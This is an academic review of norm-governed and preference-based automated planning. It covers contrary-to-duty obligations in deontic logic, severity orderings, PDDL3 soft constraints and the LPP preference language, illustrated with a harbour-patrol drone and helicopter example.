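# Norm-governed and preference-based planning in multi-agent systems: a review of prior approaches

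## What a norm-following planner has to represent

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation, the actions available to one or more agents, and their goals, and works out what the agents should do. Norm-governed planning adds rules of conduct to these inputs, and preference-based planning adds conditions that someone would like met. With either addition, there may be no course of action that satisfies everything, in which case the planner needs a way to distinguish tolerable failures from bad ones.

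In an example from *Severity-Sensitive Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Planning* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2018), a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a harbour. They have to watch a restricted area off the shore and stop unauthorised boats that enter it, but there are not always enough of them to do both.

### Plans, policies and breakable rules

A state describes how things stand at one moment, such as where the drone is, whether a boat has entered the area, and whether headquarters knows. Actions change the state. A goal is a condition that the final state has to meet, for example that the area is clear of intruders. If every action has one predictable result, a plan can be a list of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Carrying out the plan produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions. Two plans can reach the same goal by trajectories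 of very different quality. For instance, one may leave the harbour unwatched for an hour.

A fixed list of actions is not enough when actions have chance outcomes, because the agents cannot know in advance which state they will be in at a later step. They need a policy, which is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward, which is a number the agent earns at each step. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. The probabilities and rewards depend only on the present state and action, so an MDP can represent a rule with a deadline only if the state includes a record of the past. For a team whose members share one reward and each see only part of the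 state, the corresponding model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

A norm is a rule about ideal behaviour that an agent can break, unlike a hard constraint such as a helicopter's inability to be in two places at once. Gasparini and colleagues describe several ways that even a well-meaning team can break a norm. The team may lack the resources to comply, it may break one norm now to avoid breaking a more serious one later, or an action may turn out badly. The team can also break a norm by doing nothing, because the world can enter a forbidden state unless somebody acts.

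A soft constraint is a condition that a plan should meet but may violate, with some loss of quality. Norms and soft constraints can look identical in a planner's input, since a plan may violate either. They differ in what follows a violation, because people write further rules about what to do once someone has broken a norm. Those rules are surprisingly hard to formalise.

### Obligations that begin with a violation

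*Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* (Prakken and Sergot, 1997) discusses an imaginary set of regulations for holiday cottages. There must be no fence around the cottage, but if there is one, it must be white. The ban on fences is the primary obligation. The colour rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as an obligation that is in force only if someone has violated another one. An owner who puts up a fence and then paints it white has carried out a repair.

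Repairing a violation does not erase it. Prakken and Sergot stress that an owner with a white fence complies with the rule about colour but still has to pay any fine for having a fence. They contrast this with an exception that permits a fence if the cottage is by the sea, in which case the owner has violated nothing. Some logicians had treated contrary-to-duty rules like exceptions, so that the second rule switches off the first. Prakken and Sergot reject this because the violation is then no longer represented. If a planner treated white paint as cancelling the ban, building a white fence would score as well as building none, and the planner would have no basis for preferring the open garden.

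Standard deontic logic, the traditional formal theory of obligation, has no good way to state such rules. In this logic, O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*" and is true when *p* holds in every ideal possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. Two principles follow. Under principle K, if it ought to be that *p* implies *q*, and it ought to be that *p*, then it ought to be that *q*. Under principle D, it can never be that both *p* and its negation ought to hold, because there is always at least one ideal world and *p* cannot be both true and false in it.

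Every world with a white fence has a fence in it, so if there ought to be a white fence, there ought to be a fence, which contradicts the ban on fences. Prakken and Sergot trace the problem to the two-way split between ideal and non-ideal worlds. All the ideal worlds are fenceless, and the theory does not distinguish between a white fence and a green one in the remaining worlds.

The best-known version of the puzzle is due to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. It has four sentences:

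1. It ought to be that a certain man goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Most people find these four statements consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features. Write *g* for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them". The most literal rendering is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*, where ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". Braga, Haeulser and Santos (2017), in *Modeling Normative Multi-Agent Systems from a Kelsenian Perspective*, derive a contradiction from these formulas. Principle K turns the second formula into O*g* → O*t*, which together with O*g* gives O*t* (he ought to tell them). The third and fourth formulas together give O¬*t* (he ought not to tell them), and principle D rules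 out having both.

The literal rendering places the O outside the conditional in one of the two conditional sentences and inside it in the other. An obvious remedy is to write both the same way. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, try the options on a variant about a man who ought not to eat fast food, and each one fails.

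| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | The set is contradictory |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

The middle row fails because the man goes in every ideal world. Any conditional that begins "if he does not go" is then true in all of those worlds, because none of them is a counterexample. The opposite recommendation, O(¬*g* → *t*), is therefore also true, so the formula gives no guidance to a man who has stayed at home. The last row fails for a similar reason, since the man does not in fact go, and in classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is automatically true.

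Attaching dates to obligations handles some duties that arise from breaking other duties, but Prakken and Sergot give two reasons why it is not a general solution. It works when someone breaks a promise on Monday and ought to apologise on Tuesday, because by then the breach is past and nobody can undo it. However, a fence and its colour exist at the same time, so dates cannot separate them. The second reason is more relevant to planning. If someone ought to attend a neighbour's birthday party and later ought to pay taxes, missing the party puts every previously ideal future out of reach. A theory that works with ideal futures alone then has to select new ones, and nothing in it guarantees that the taxes get paid in those. An agent that replans after a failure faces the same problem, because its remaining duties must still apply after it has broken one.

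Braga and colleagues argue that the puzzle of contrary-to-duty obligations matters for software because autonomous agents sometimes depart from their norms to pursue their own goals, and fault-tolerant systems need corrective actions that start exactly when something has gone wrong. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) still lists these obligations among the known difficulties of standard deontic logics.

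### Ranking the non-ideal worlds

The most widely used repair replaces the split between ideal and non-ideal worlds with an ordering from better to worse. Bengt Hansson introduced the idea in 1969, and David Lewis developed it in the 1970s. Logicians call these systems dyadic because their obligations take two arguments. The conditional obligation O(*p* | *q*) means that *p* ought to hold whenever *q* holds, and it is true when *p* holds in the best worlds where *q* holds. A world violates the obligation if *q* holds there and *p* does not.

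For the cottage, the ordering ranks worlds without a fence first, worlds with a white fence next and worlds with any other fence last. There ought to be no fence because the best worlds overall have none, but if there is a fence, it ought to be white because the best worlds with a fence have a white one. The two statements no longer conflict because they concern different sets of worlds. *On the Two Faces of Deontics* gives an example with the same structure, St Paul's advice to the unmarried that abstinence is best but that, for those who cannot manage it, marrying is better than burning.

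Chisholm's example fits as well. Pigozzi and van der Torre rank the counterpart of "goes and tells" first, then "goes without telling", then "stays at home and says nothing", then "stays at home after saying he would come". The obligations require only that "goes and tells" rank first and that, among the worlds where he stays at home, saying nothing rank above saying he would come. The four sentences do not settle whether turning up unannounced is better or worse than not turning up at all. To settle that, someone has to specify separately how grave each violation is.

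Under this ordering, we can no longer infer from "given that he does not go, he ought not to tell them" and the fact that he does not go that he ought not to tell them. Allowing both this inference and the one from "he ought to go" and "given that he goes, he ought to tell them" to "he ought to tell them" would bring back the old contradiction. Prakken and Sergot accept the restriction. In their account, a contrary-to-duty obligation takes full effect only when its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can avoid it any longer. This suits planning rather well. As long as the patrol boat can still reach an intruder, the planner should aim to intercept it rather than treat a missed interception as settled and go straight to filing the report.

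A deeper complaint is that these logics accept sets of rules that conflict. Suppose a cottage has three rules: there must be no dog; if there is a dog, there must be a warning sign; there must be no sign. An ordering of worlds can satisfy all three, since the best worlds can have neither dog nor sign while the best worlds with a dog have a sign. Prakken and Sergot think that on a natural reading the rules conflict. In their view, owning a dog should not release anybody from an unrelated ban on signs, and more generally a non-ideal world should still be as close to the ideal as possible. They tried to build this requirement into the ordering but found that they could not do so using only obligations derived from the ordering. They then sketched a system that compares worlds by the norms they violate, counting only explicitly stated norms.

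Gasparini and colleagues also start from explicit norms, and use the semantics of van der Torre and Tan's Prohairetic Deontic Logic, another member of the preference-based family. If nothing is known about severity, they count one world as better than another exactly when the norms it violates are a strict subset of the norms the other violates. This rule is enough to rank a repaired violation below compliance and above an unrepaired violation. The open garden ranks first because it violates nothing, followed by the white fence, which violates only the ban, and then the green fence, which violates both the ban and the colour rule.

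In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, Parent (2026) also ranks worlds by inclusion of their sets of violated obligations, and adds a treatment of exceptions. The example, from the philosopher John Horty, is that one ought not to eat with one's fingers, but ought to if served asparagus. On the older semantics, nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but they do in the best worlds where asparagus is served. So asparagus is not served in any of the best worlds. It follows that one ought not to be served asparagus, and a planner that took this ranking literally would try to avoid it.

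Parent treats a general rule as not violated where a more specific rule overrides it, and uses a second ordering, of how normal worlds are, to decide which obligations hold. To distinguish exceptions from contrary-to-duty rules, Parent's definition lets a specific rule override a general one only if the specific rule's condition is compatible with obeying the general one. Being served asparagus is compatible with keeping one's fingers clean, so the asparagus rule is an exception. Having a fence is incompatible with obeying the ban on fences, so the rule about white paint does not override the ban, which remains violated. Parent leaves to future work the use of priorities to represent the different strengths of obligations.

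### How grave is a violation?

Comparing sets of violations leaves many pairs of outcomes undecided. If the drone abandons its watch in one outcome and an intruder goes unchallenged in another, neither set of violations contains the other. To decide such cases, the planner needs a severity order, which ranks norms by how serious it is to violate them. This order may be partial, leaving some pairs of norms unranked.

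Gasparini and colleagues argue that severity should come in qualitative levels, and they cite two precedents. The first is fair labelling in criminal law, the principle that the names and categories of offences should, in the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth's words, "represent fairly the nature and magnitude of the law-breaking". The division between misdemeanours and felonies in the United States is an example. The second is the classification of documents as restricted, secret and so on. As they read it, revealing a single document at a higher level is always worse than revealing any number at a lower one. They add that courts and other authorities fix sanctions after the event, in light of the circumstances, so an agent deciding what to do often knows only that one violation is worse than another, not by how much.

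Fair labelling is a reason to keep kinds of offence apart, but it does not imply that no number of minor offences could be as bad as one major offence. Document classification better supports that claim, though even there enough restricted papers might together let a reader work out a secret. The precedents do show that some rule-makers want strict levels, and that a planner for these users should be able to express them.

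The usual alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a number and adds up the results. If a minor violation has a weight of 1 and a grave one 100, then 101 minor violations outweigh the grave one. Gasparini and colleagues call this kind of result an additive fallacy, a phrase they take from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Kagan used it to criticise the assumption that the moral status of an act is a sum of separate contributions from its features, so that a feature which matters in one case must matter in the same way in every other. One can agree with Kagan and still believe that enough small wrongs outweigh a large one, so his argument does not by itself support severity levels.

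Adding up weighted violations can sometimes preserve strict levels. If each minor violation has a weight of 1 and no trajectory can contain more than 50 of them, a grave violation with a weight of 100 is never outweighed, at least when outcomes are certain. The other standard method is a lexicographic order, which compares outcomes on the most important criterion first and uses lesser criteria only to break ties. It preserves strict levels however many minor violations there are.

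Contrary-to-duty obligations make severity unnecessary in principle, as Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge. Given any ranking of worlds into levels, one can write a norm that requires the top level, a second that requires the next level if the top one is missed, and so on down. But whoever writes these norms must already know the complete ranking, which the norms were supposed to produce.

### The harbour norms and four questions

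The harbour combines both ingredients. It has five norms.

| Norm | Content | Role | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | The drone must monitor the restricted area | Primary | Lowest |
| O2 | If the drone is not monitoring, the helicopter must | Contrary-to-duty to O1 | Middle |
| O3 | If an unauthorised boat is detected, at least one agent must intercept it | Primary | Highest |
| O4 | If no agent intercepts a detected boat, headquarters must receive a report | Contrary-to-duty to O3 | Highest |
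| O5 | The drone must not reveal its location | Primary | Lowest |

The severity order does not compare O3 with O4, or O1 with O5. An unreported incursion is still worse than a reported one, because it violates both O3 and O4, while a reported one violates only O3. This ranking follows from the contrary-to-duty structure and does not depend on the severity order.

Two physical facts link the norms. A drone that intercepts a boat gives away its location, and the helicopter cannot monitor and intercept at the same time. Suppose an intruder has appeared and the patrol boat is elsewhere. If the helicopter intercepts while the drone keeps watch, the team violates nothing. If the drone intercepts and the helicopter takes over the watch, the team violates O1 and O5. If the drone keeps watch, nobody intercepts and a report goes out, the team violates only O3. The third outcome is worse than the second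 despite having fewer violations, because O3 is graver than O1 and O5. Gasparini and colleagues' algorithm turns such comparisons into a ranking of all possible states.

Four questions bring out how much of this a given approach to planning can represent.

1. Does a repaired violation rank below compliance and above an unrepaired violation? In the harbour, intercepting the boat should beat reporting it, and reporting it should beat doing neither. An approach can go wrong at either end, by treating the report as a full substitute for interception or by giving no credit for it.

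2. Can a grave violation be placed beyond outweighing by lesser ones, and can norms be left uncompared? No number of exposures of the drone should add up to an ignored intruder. Leaving O1 and O5 uncompared is also different from calling them equal. If they were exactly equal, making one of them slightly worse would settle the choice between them, whereas two uncompared norms can stay uncompared after a small change.

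3. Does the approach count repeated and delayed violations? A drone that reveals its location five times has done worse than one that reveals it once, and a report that arrives the next morning is of little use. O4 as written has no deadline. Adding one means judging stretches of a trajectory, or enlarging the state so that it records which obligations are pending.

4. Does it cover chance and several agents? Suppose the helicopter is low on fuel. The drone can intercept, which is certain to violate O5, or keep watch and accept some risk that the boat gets through. A weighted sum settles this by multiplying the weights by the probabilities. A lexicographic comparison of expected violations favours interception however small the reduction in risk, which may be more caution than the harbour's owners want. O3 also asks for "at least one" interceptor, so agents that each see only part of the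 harbour have to arrange that somebody goes and that they do not all leave their posts to do it.

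## Weighted preferences in the planning language PDDL3

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard format for describing planning problems, which lets different planners work on the same problems. Its third version, PDDL3, added soft constraints, which are conditions that a plan may violate. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) presents the language, which had its first large test at that year's International Planning Competition. PDDL3 allows a simple treatment of norms, in which each norm is a soft constraint with a penalty for violating it, and the planner searches for the plan with the smallest total penalty.

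Gasparini and colleagues object that the designer has to supply numbers and that approaches of this kind do not support contrary-to-duty constraints. They are right about the numbers, but PDDL3 handles repair better than they suggest.

### Preferences and the metric

A user makes a condition soft by labelling it `preference` and, usually, giving it a name. A plan that fails the condition is still valid. The condition may concern only the final state, or it may concern the whole trajectory, using one of these operators:

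| Operator | When a trajectory satisfies it |
|---|---|
| `always p` | *p* is true in every state |
| `sometime p` | *p* is true in at least one state |
| `within t p` | *p* is true in some state no later than time *t* |
| `at-most-once p` | *p* is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| `sometime-after p q` | whenever *p* is true, *q* is true in the same state or a later one |
| `sometime-before p q` | whenever *p* is true, *q* was true in an earlier state |
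| `always-within t p q` | whenever *p* is true, *q* is true at that moment or at most *t* later |

In plans without clock times, *t* counts steps. The competition version of the language does not allow one operator inside another.

The expression `(is-violated name)` counts the preferences with that name that the plan violates. In Gerevini and Long's example, the preference is that every tourist visits Paris at some point. If this is written as a single preference, a plan in which three tourists never visit Paris has a count of 1. If each tourist has a separate preference under the same name, the count is 3.

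The designer combines the violation counts for the preferences in a metric, a formula for the planner to minimise. It is usually a weighted sum, *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *v* is the count for a preference and *w* its weight. In Gerevini and Long's example, preference p1 says that a truck is always clean and has weight 10. Preference p2, with weight 5, says that a package ends up in Paris and that the truck is clean at some point. A third preference, p3, has weight 1. A plan that fails p1 and p3 scores 10 + 1 = 11, while a plan that fails p2 and p3 scores 5 + 1 = 6, so the second plan is better.

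These weights happen to give a strict order of importance, since 10 is more than 5 + 1, but only if each preference can be counted at most once.

### The harbour norms as preferences

With one intruder, the five harbour norms can be written like this:

```
(preference O1 (always (monitoring drone)))
(preference O2 (always (or (monitoring drone)
                           (monitoring helicopter))))
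(preference O3 (sometime-after (detected boat)
                               (intercepted boat)))
(preference O4 (sometime-after (detected boat)
                               (or (intercepted boat)
                                   (reported boat))))
(preference O5 (always (not (revealed drone))))
```

O2 originally read "if the drone is not monitoring, the helicopter must". In the version above, the drone or the helicopter must always be monitoring. The two are equivalent in classical logic, because a state violates each of them only when neither aircraft is monitoring. O4 is reworded in the same way.

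Suppose each norm counts at most once per plan. The two least severe norms, O1 and O5, can have a weight of 1 each. Together they cost 2, so O2 needs at least 3 to outweigh them. All three then cost 5, so O3 and O4 need at least 6. The weights 1, 3 and 6 give these results:

| What the team does | Norms violated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter intercepts, drone watches | none | 0 |
| Drone intercepts, helicopter watches | O1, O5 | 2 |
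| Drone intercepts, nobody watches | O1, O2, O5 | 5 |
| Drone watches, nobody intercepts, a report goes out | O3 | 6 |
| Drone watches, nobody intercepts, no report | O3, O4 | 12 |

This is the order the harbour's owners want, and the part of it that concerns repair holds for any positive weights. Any state that breaks O2 also breaks O1, because if nobody is watching, the drone is not watching. An unrepaired violation therefore breaks both preferences, a repaired one breaks only the primary preference, and compliance breaks neither. Other things being equal, the sum puts these three outcomes in the right order. The same argument works for any contrary-to-duty norm whose violation implies a violation of the primary norm.

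This property depends on the deadlines. Suppose O3 allows five steps for interception and O4 allows ten steps for either interception or a report. A team that misses O4 has also missed O3. But if O4 allowed only three steps, a team that intercepted the boat at the fourth step without reporting it would satisfy O3 and violate O4, so it would be penalised for failing to repair a violation that never happened.

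The encoding does not record that O2 is a response to breaking O1, and the same line could express an independent rule that somebody must always watch the area. This omission matters if the planner has to explain to an operator why the helicopter took off, or if a designer wants software to catch mismatched deadlines. Gerevini and Long list conditional preferences among possible extensions of the language.

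The missing link does not affect how outcomes are ranked, though. The same states violate O2 and the "drone or helicopter" condition, so replacing one with the other would leave Gasparini and colleagues' own ranking unchanged. Their criticism therefore applies to what a designer can state in PDDL3, and much less to which plans rank highest.

They also describe PDDL3 and similar approaches as limited to deterministic problems with a single agent. PDDL3 has no chance outcomes, but one planner can choose actions for several vehicles, as in the competition problems with fleets of trucks. When one planner chooses for all the agents, "at least one agent must intercept" is easy to write. PDDL3 does not help when each agent sees only part of the harbour and has to decide for itself.

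### One lapse or twenty

A plan either satisfies an `always` preference or violates it. If the drone leaves its post for one step out of twenty, the violation count for O1 is 1, and it is still 1 if the drone stays away for all twenty. After the first violation, returning to the post does not reduce this count, so if actions have costs, the planner will favour plans that leave the drone where it is. This is a serious weakness because a norm should continue to apply after its first violation.

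Gerevini and Long say that PDDL3 does not distinguish degrees of satisfaction. They suggest that later versions could measure how long a plan violates an `always` condition or by how much it misses a deadline.

Preferences in the preconditions of actions work differently, because a plan is penalised each time it violates one. A precondition must normally hold before an action can take place, but if it is only a preference, the action can go ahead anyway. In one competition domain, trucks buy goods at markets and carry them to depots. Under a soft precondition, a truck should not drive away while purchased goods are still waiting at the market. A plan in which trucks do so three times receives three penalties.

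O5 could be encoded as a soft precondition on the intercept action, which would penalize the team whenever the drone is the interceptor. O1 is harder to encode because the drone can violate it by doing nothing. A modeller could add a clock action that must occur at every step and attach O1 to it, or write a separate preference for each time step under a shared name.

A designer can also approximate degrees of failure with several preferences. In one problem from the same trucking domain, a plan receives a penalty of 12, 10 or 8 if it stores a product only up to the first, second or third level, and no penalty if it reaches the fourth. In the harbour, one preference for a report within five steps and another for a report within twenty would rank a late report above no report but below a prompt one.

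### What strict severity costs

Counting every lapse makes it more expensive to keep the severity levels apart. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each norm can count once per step. O1 and O5 together can now cost 2 × 20 = 40, so a single violation of O2 needs a weight of 41. Twenty violations of O2 cost 820, which with the other 40 makes 860, so O3 and O4 need a weight of 861. In general, if level *k* has weight *w*ₖ and contains *n*ₖ norms, and the plan has *T* steps, the smallest whole-number weight for the next level is

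*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ(1 + *n*ₖ*T*).

With *T* = 1 this gives 1, 3 and 6 again. With 1,000 steps it gives 1, 2,001 and 2,003,001. Computers can handle such numbers, but the designer has to know in advance how long a plan can be. The weights also depend on one another. Adding a third minor norm to the 20-step harbour raises the upper weights from 41 and 861 to 61 and 1,281, although the existing norms are no more important than before. As with any weighted sum, the guarantee holds only when outcomes are certain.

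Gerevini and Long describe a similar difficulty with resources. To give a constraint priority over fuel or time, its weight has to exceed any possible consumption, and there may be no way to find that maximum. Their remedy is a non-linear metric such as

violations of C + (1 − 1/total time).

For plans lasting at least one time unit, the part in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so it can break ties between plans but never outweigh a violation of C. The same idea works for norms. The planner can minimise *c* + *g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = *b* + *a*/(*a* + 1) and *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of minor, middle and grave violations. However long the plan is, no number of less serious violations can then outweigh a more serious one. However, many planning methods need costs that they can add up one action at a time, and this formula does not have that form.

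Any formula will compare O1 and O5, since even equal weights make their violations equally bad. Gerevini and Long considered setting priorities qualitatively but chose numbers as a simple first attempt. The language LPP, also from 2006, ranks alternatives instead.

### Planners for PDDL3, in 2006 and since

The 2006 competition had 978 problems and 12 planners, 5 of which could handle PDDL3's new features, according to the results Gerevini presented in *5th International Planning Competition*. Three of its categories involved preferences: "simple" (soft goals only), "qualitative" (which added soft trajectory constraints) and "complex" (which also involved time and numbers). The planner SGPlan5 took every first place in all three. *Constraint partitioning for solving planning problems with trajectory constraints and goal preferences*, by SGPlan5's developers Hsu, Wah and colleagues, describes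 a method that divides the constraints of a large problem among smaller subproblems.

HPlan-P came second in all five qualitative domains. *Planning with Temporally Extended Preferences by Heuristic Search*, by Baier, Hussell and colleagues, describes its method. HPlan-P turns each temporal preference into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks whether the plan so far has met the condition, and uses counters to record each failure of a soft precondition. For every partial plan, it computes the best score the plan could still reach, assuming that the plan fails no further soft preconditions and satisfies every temporal preference it has not already ruled out. If this score is worse than that of a complete plan already found, HPlan-P discards the partial plan.

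These rankings compare the planners only with one another. Haslum, who later looked for optimal solutions to the competition problems, notes that no optimal planner had solved most of them, so nobody knew how good the winning plans were in absolute terms. Gerevini and Saetti (2009), in *Deterministic Planning in the Fifth International Planning Competition*, list the quality of plans with soft goals or constraints among the issues still open.

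The later paper *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) shows how to handle soft goals with ordinary planners, which do not support preferences but can minimise the total cost of actions. It replaces each soft goal with a compulsory dummy goal. The planner can achieve the dummy goal at the end of the plan either with a zero-cost "collect" action, available only if the plan has met the soft goal, or with a "forgo" action whose cost equals the penalty for missing it. In the paper's experiments, ordinary planners working on translated problems did better than planners built specially for soft goals.

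Percassi and Gerevini (2019), in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, extend the translation to trajectory preferences by adding flags. In the harbour, any action that takes the drone off its watch would set a flag for O1, which would add 1 to the plan's cost at the end. They ran seven ordinary planners on the 100 problems of the 2006 qualitative track and compared them with LPRPG-P, a leading planner with built-in support for preferences. A planner's score on each problem was the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of its own, for a maximum total of 100. Five of the seven beat LPRPG-P's total of 69.8, and the best reached 78.5. However, LPRPG-P scored 18.7 out of 20 in the trucks-and-markets domain, where no other planner reached 10. Percassi and Gerevini attribute this mainly to the large number of soft goals there, so how well the translation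 works evidently depends on the kind of preference.

Today a designer would probably have to use such a translation. According to its documentation, the planner Fast Downward supports action costs that are non-negative whole numbers, but not soft goals or preferences. Planning.wiki's *The Fast Downward Planning System* estimates that nearly 70% of modern planning systems build on Fast Downward and that few of them change how it reads its input. Unified Planning, a software library that connects to many planners, can represent optional goals with positive values, according to its *Problem Representation* page. But its *Available Engines* overview lists metrics for plan length, action costs, finishing time and final value, and none for violated preferences.

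Recent research on the trajectory operators mostly concerns hard constraints. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) translates hard trajectory constraints without first listing every combination of objects, which makes the translated problems far smaller. *Polyscene* (2026) uses PDDL3 constraints and preferences to generate scenarios. *Configuration Migration Planning through Decoupled Modeling and Searching* (2026), which plans the order of updates to a system, encodes its preferences by hand. An update in the wrong order sets a "violated" flag, and the plan must incur a penalty before it can continue. If incurring the penalty also clears the flag, this encoding can penalize every violation, which an `always` preference cannot do.

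### Norms in a classical planner

Krzisch and Meneguzzi's *Planning in a Normative System* builds norms into the search itself. It uses classical planning, where every action has one predictable result, and defines two kinds of norm. A conditional norm consists of an obligation or prohibition, a context, an action and a penalty. In the paper's example, an agent in England must drive on the left or incur a penalty of 20. An agent violates a conditional norm in a particular state, by taking a forbidden action or failing to take a required one while the context holds. The other kind uses the PDDL3 operators and applies to a whole trajectory.

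Their planners can look for a plan that complies with all norms, a plan that violates some norm, or a plan that minimises action costs plus penalties. They suggest that an agent entering an unfamiliar system might deliberately violate a norm to find out what the sanctions are.

Two of the planners adapt Graphplan, an algorithm that maps out which facts and actions are possible at each step and then searches backwards from the goal. The naive version finds all solutions of a given length and filters them. The improved version abandons a partial plan as soon as it breaks a conditional norm, but it does not handle temporal norms, because tracking their status while searching backwards is too cumbersome.

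The other two planners search forwards, always extending the partial plan with the lowest cost. To do this correctly, they distinguish final violations from those that later actions could repair. Revealing the drone violates O5 permanently, but a missing report violates O4 only if the plan ends without one. The planners add the penalty for a final violation immediately. When a partial plan reaches the goal with a repairable violation, they add the penalty then and put the plan back in the queue. If every action costs 1 and O4 has a penalty of 6, a plan that takes one more action to send the report will move ahead of a plan that stops without reporting. The search therefore finds repairs whenever they cost less than the penalty they avoid.

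Krzisch and Meneguzzi measured running times in two domains. In blocksworld, a standard test, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks. In the drink-driving domain, agents travel between places with bars, can get drunk and sleep it off, and must not drive while drunk. When norms were conditional and plans had to comply fully, every planner except the improved Graphplan had failed by about the fiftieth of 100 increasingly hard blocksworld problems. In the drink-driving domain, the forward planners were faster than both versions of Graphplan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest that blocksworld may allow more parallel actions, or that their drink-driving problems may have been easier.

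With temporal norms, the naive Graphplan solved only small blocksworld problems. The two forward planners performed similarly, although the one that stored the status of each norm was faster on large problems than the one that rechecked the plan every time. Minimum-cost planning is the kind that matters for repair and severity, but the published results for it cover only temporal norms in blocksworld. They report planning times but not which norms the plans broke.

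The conditional norms come closer than PDDL3 to expressing the purpose of a contrary-to-duty obligation. A norm can have "the drone is not monitoring" as its context and the helicopter's monitoring action as its object, so the condition is explicit in the input. Each violation belongs to a particular state, so repeated violations can also be distinguished. But severity still depends on the sum of numerical penalties, so a designer who wants strict levels of severity has to calculate the same separating weights as in PDDL3.

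## Ranked alternatives in the preference language LPP

The preference language LPP lets a user rank several outcomes within one preference, from the ideal to the barely acceptable. In PDDL3, by contrast, a plan either satisfies a preference or violates it, and numerical weights set how much each violation matters. Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith introduced LPP in 2006 in *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*. Gasparini and colleagues cite this paper when they write that such models do not support contrary-to-duty constraints. The claim is surprising for LPP, because "do this, or failing that, do the next thing" is roughly what a contrary-to-duty rule expresses.

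### The four layers of the language

*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (2011), by the same three researchers, gives the fullest account of LPP. LPP's bottom layer consists of properties that a trajectory either has or lacks. The operators `always`, `eventually`, `next` and `until` describe how conditions develop over time, `occ` expresses that an action occurs, and `final` refers to the last state. Unlike PDDL3, LPP allows one temporal operator inside another.

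The second layer ranks such properties:

*φ*₀[*v*₀] ≫ *φ*₁[*v*₁] ≫ … ≫ *φ*ₙ[*v*ₙ]

Each value *v* measures how far an alternative is from the ideal, so lower is better. The values can be numbers from 0 to 1 or words such as "good" and "bad", as long as they have a fixed order. A trajectory receives the value of the first alternative it satisfies, or the worst possible value if it satisfies none.

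In Bienvenu and colleagues' running example, Claire is tired and hungry and wants to end up at home and fed. For food, she ranks spaghetti [0] ahead of pizza [0.4] and crêpes [0.5]. For convenience, she ranks take-out [0] first, then cooking without leaving home [0.2], a restaurant [0.7], and cooking that requires a trip out [0.9].

The third layer combines preferences. A conditional preference applies only if its condition holds, and otherwise counts as fully satisfied. "And" takes the worst value among its parts, and "or" takes the best. The fourth layer offers three ways to compare plans on several preferences: `lex` compares plans lexicographically, `sum` adds the values, and `leximin` sorts each plan's values from best to worst and compares the sorted lists. This layer accepts only preferences from the layers below, so one `lex` cannot contain another.

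| Plan | Food | Convenience | "And" | "Or" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Buy ingredients, cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Eat spaghetti at a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Order a pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

If food matters most, `lex` picks the restaurant. `Leximin` and `sum` both pick the pizza.

### A repair as the second-best alternative

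The surveillance norms of the harbour fit into one ranked list, where "drone" means that the drone is monitoring the area, and likewise for the helicopter:

```
always(drone)[0]  ≫  always(drone or helicopter)[0.5]
```

A team whose drone never leaves its post scores 0. If the drone leaves and the helicopter covers every gap, the score is 0.5. If the area is ever unwatched, neither alternative holds and the score is 1. Lower scores are better, so a repaired violation correctly ranks between compliance and an unrepaired violation. The second alternative must allow "drone or helicopter" at each moment, because with `always(helicopter)` a team that switched aircraft halfway through would satisfy neither alternative and score 1 despite the repair.

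A designer could also write O1 and O2 as two separate preferences, `always(drone)` and `always(drone or helicopter)`, and combine them. The choice of combination matters a great deal.

| How O1 and O2 are combined | Compliance | Repaired violation | Unrepaired violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "And" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Or" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lex | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

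Under "And", the repair doesn't improve the result, because the worst value is already 1 once the drone has left. "Or" makes the helicopter a full substitute for the drone. The other three combinations and `leximin` all rank the outcomes correctly.

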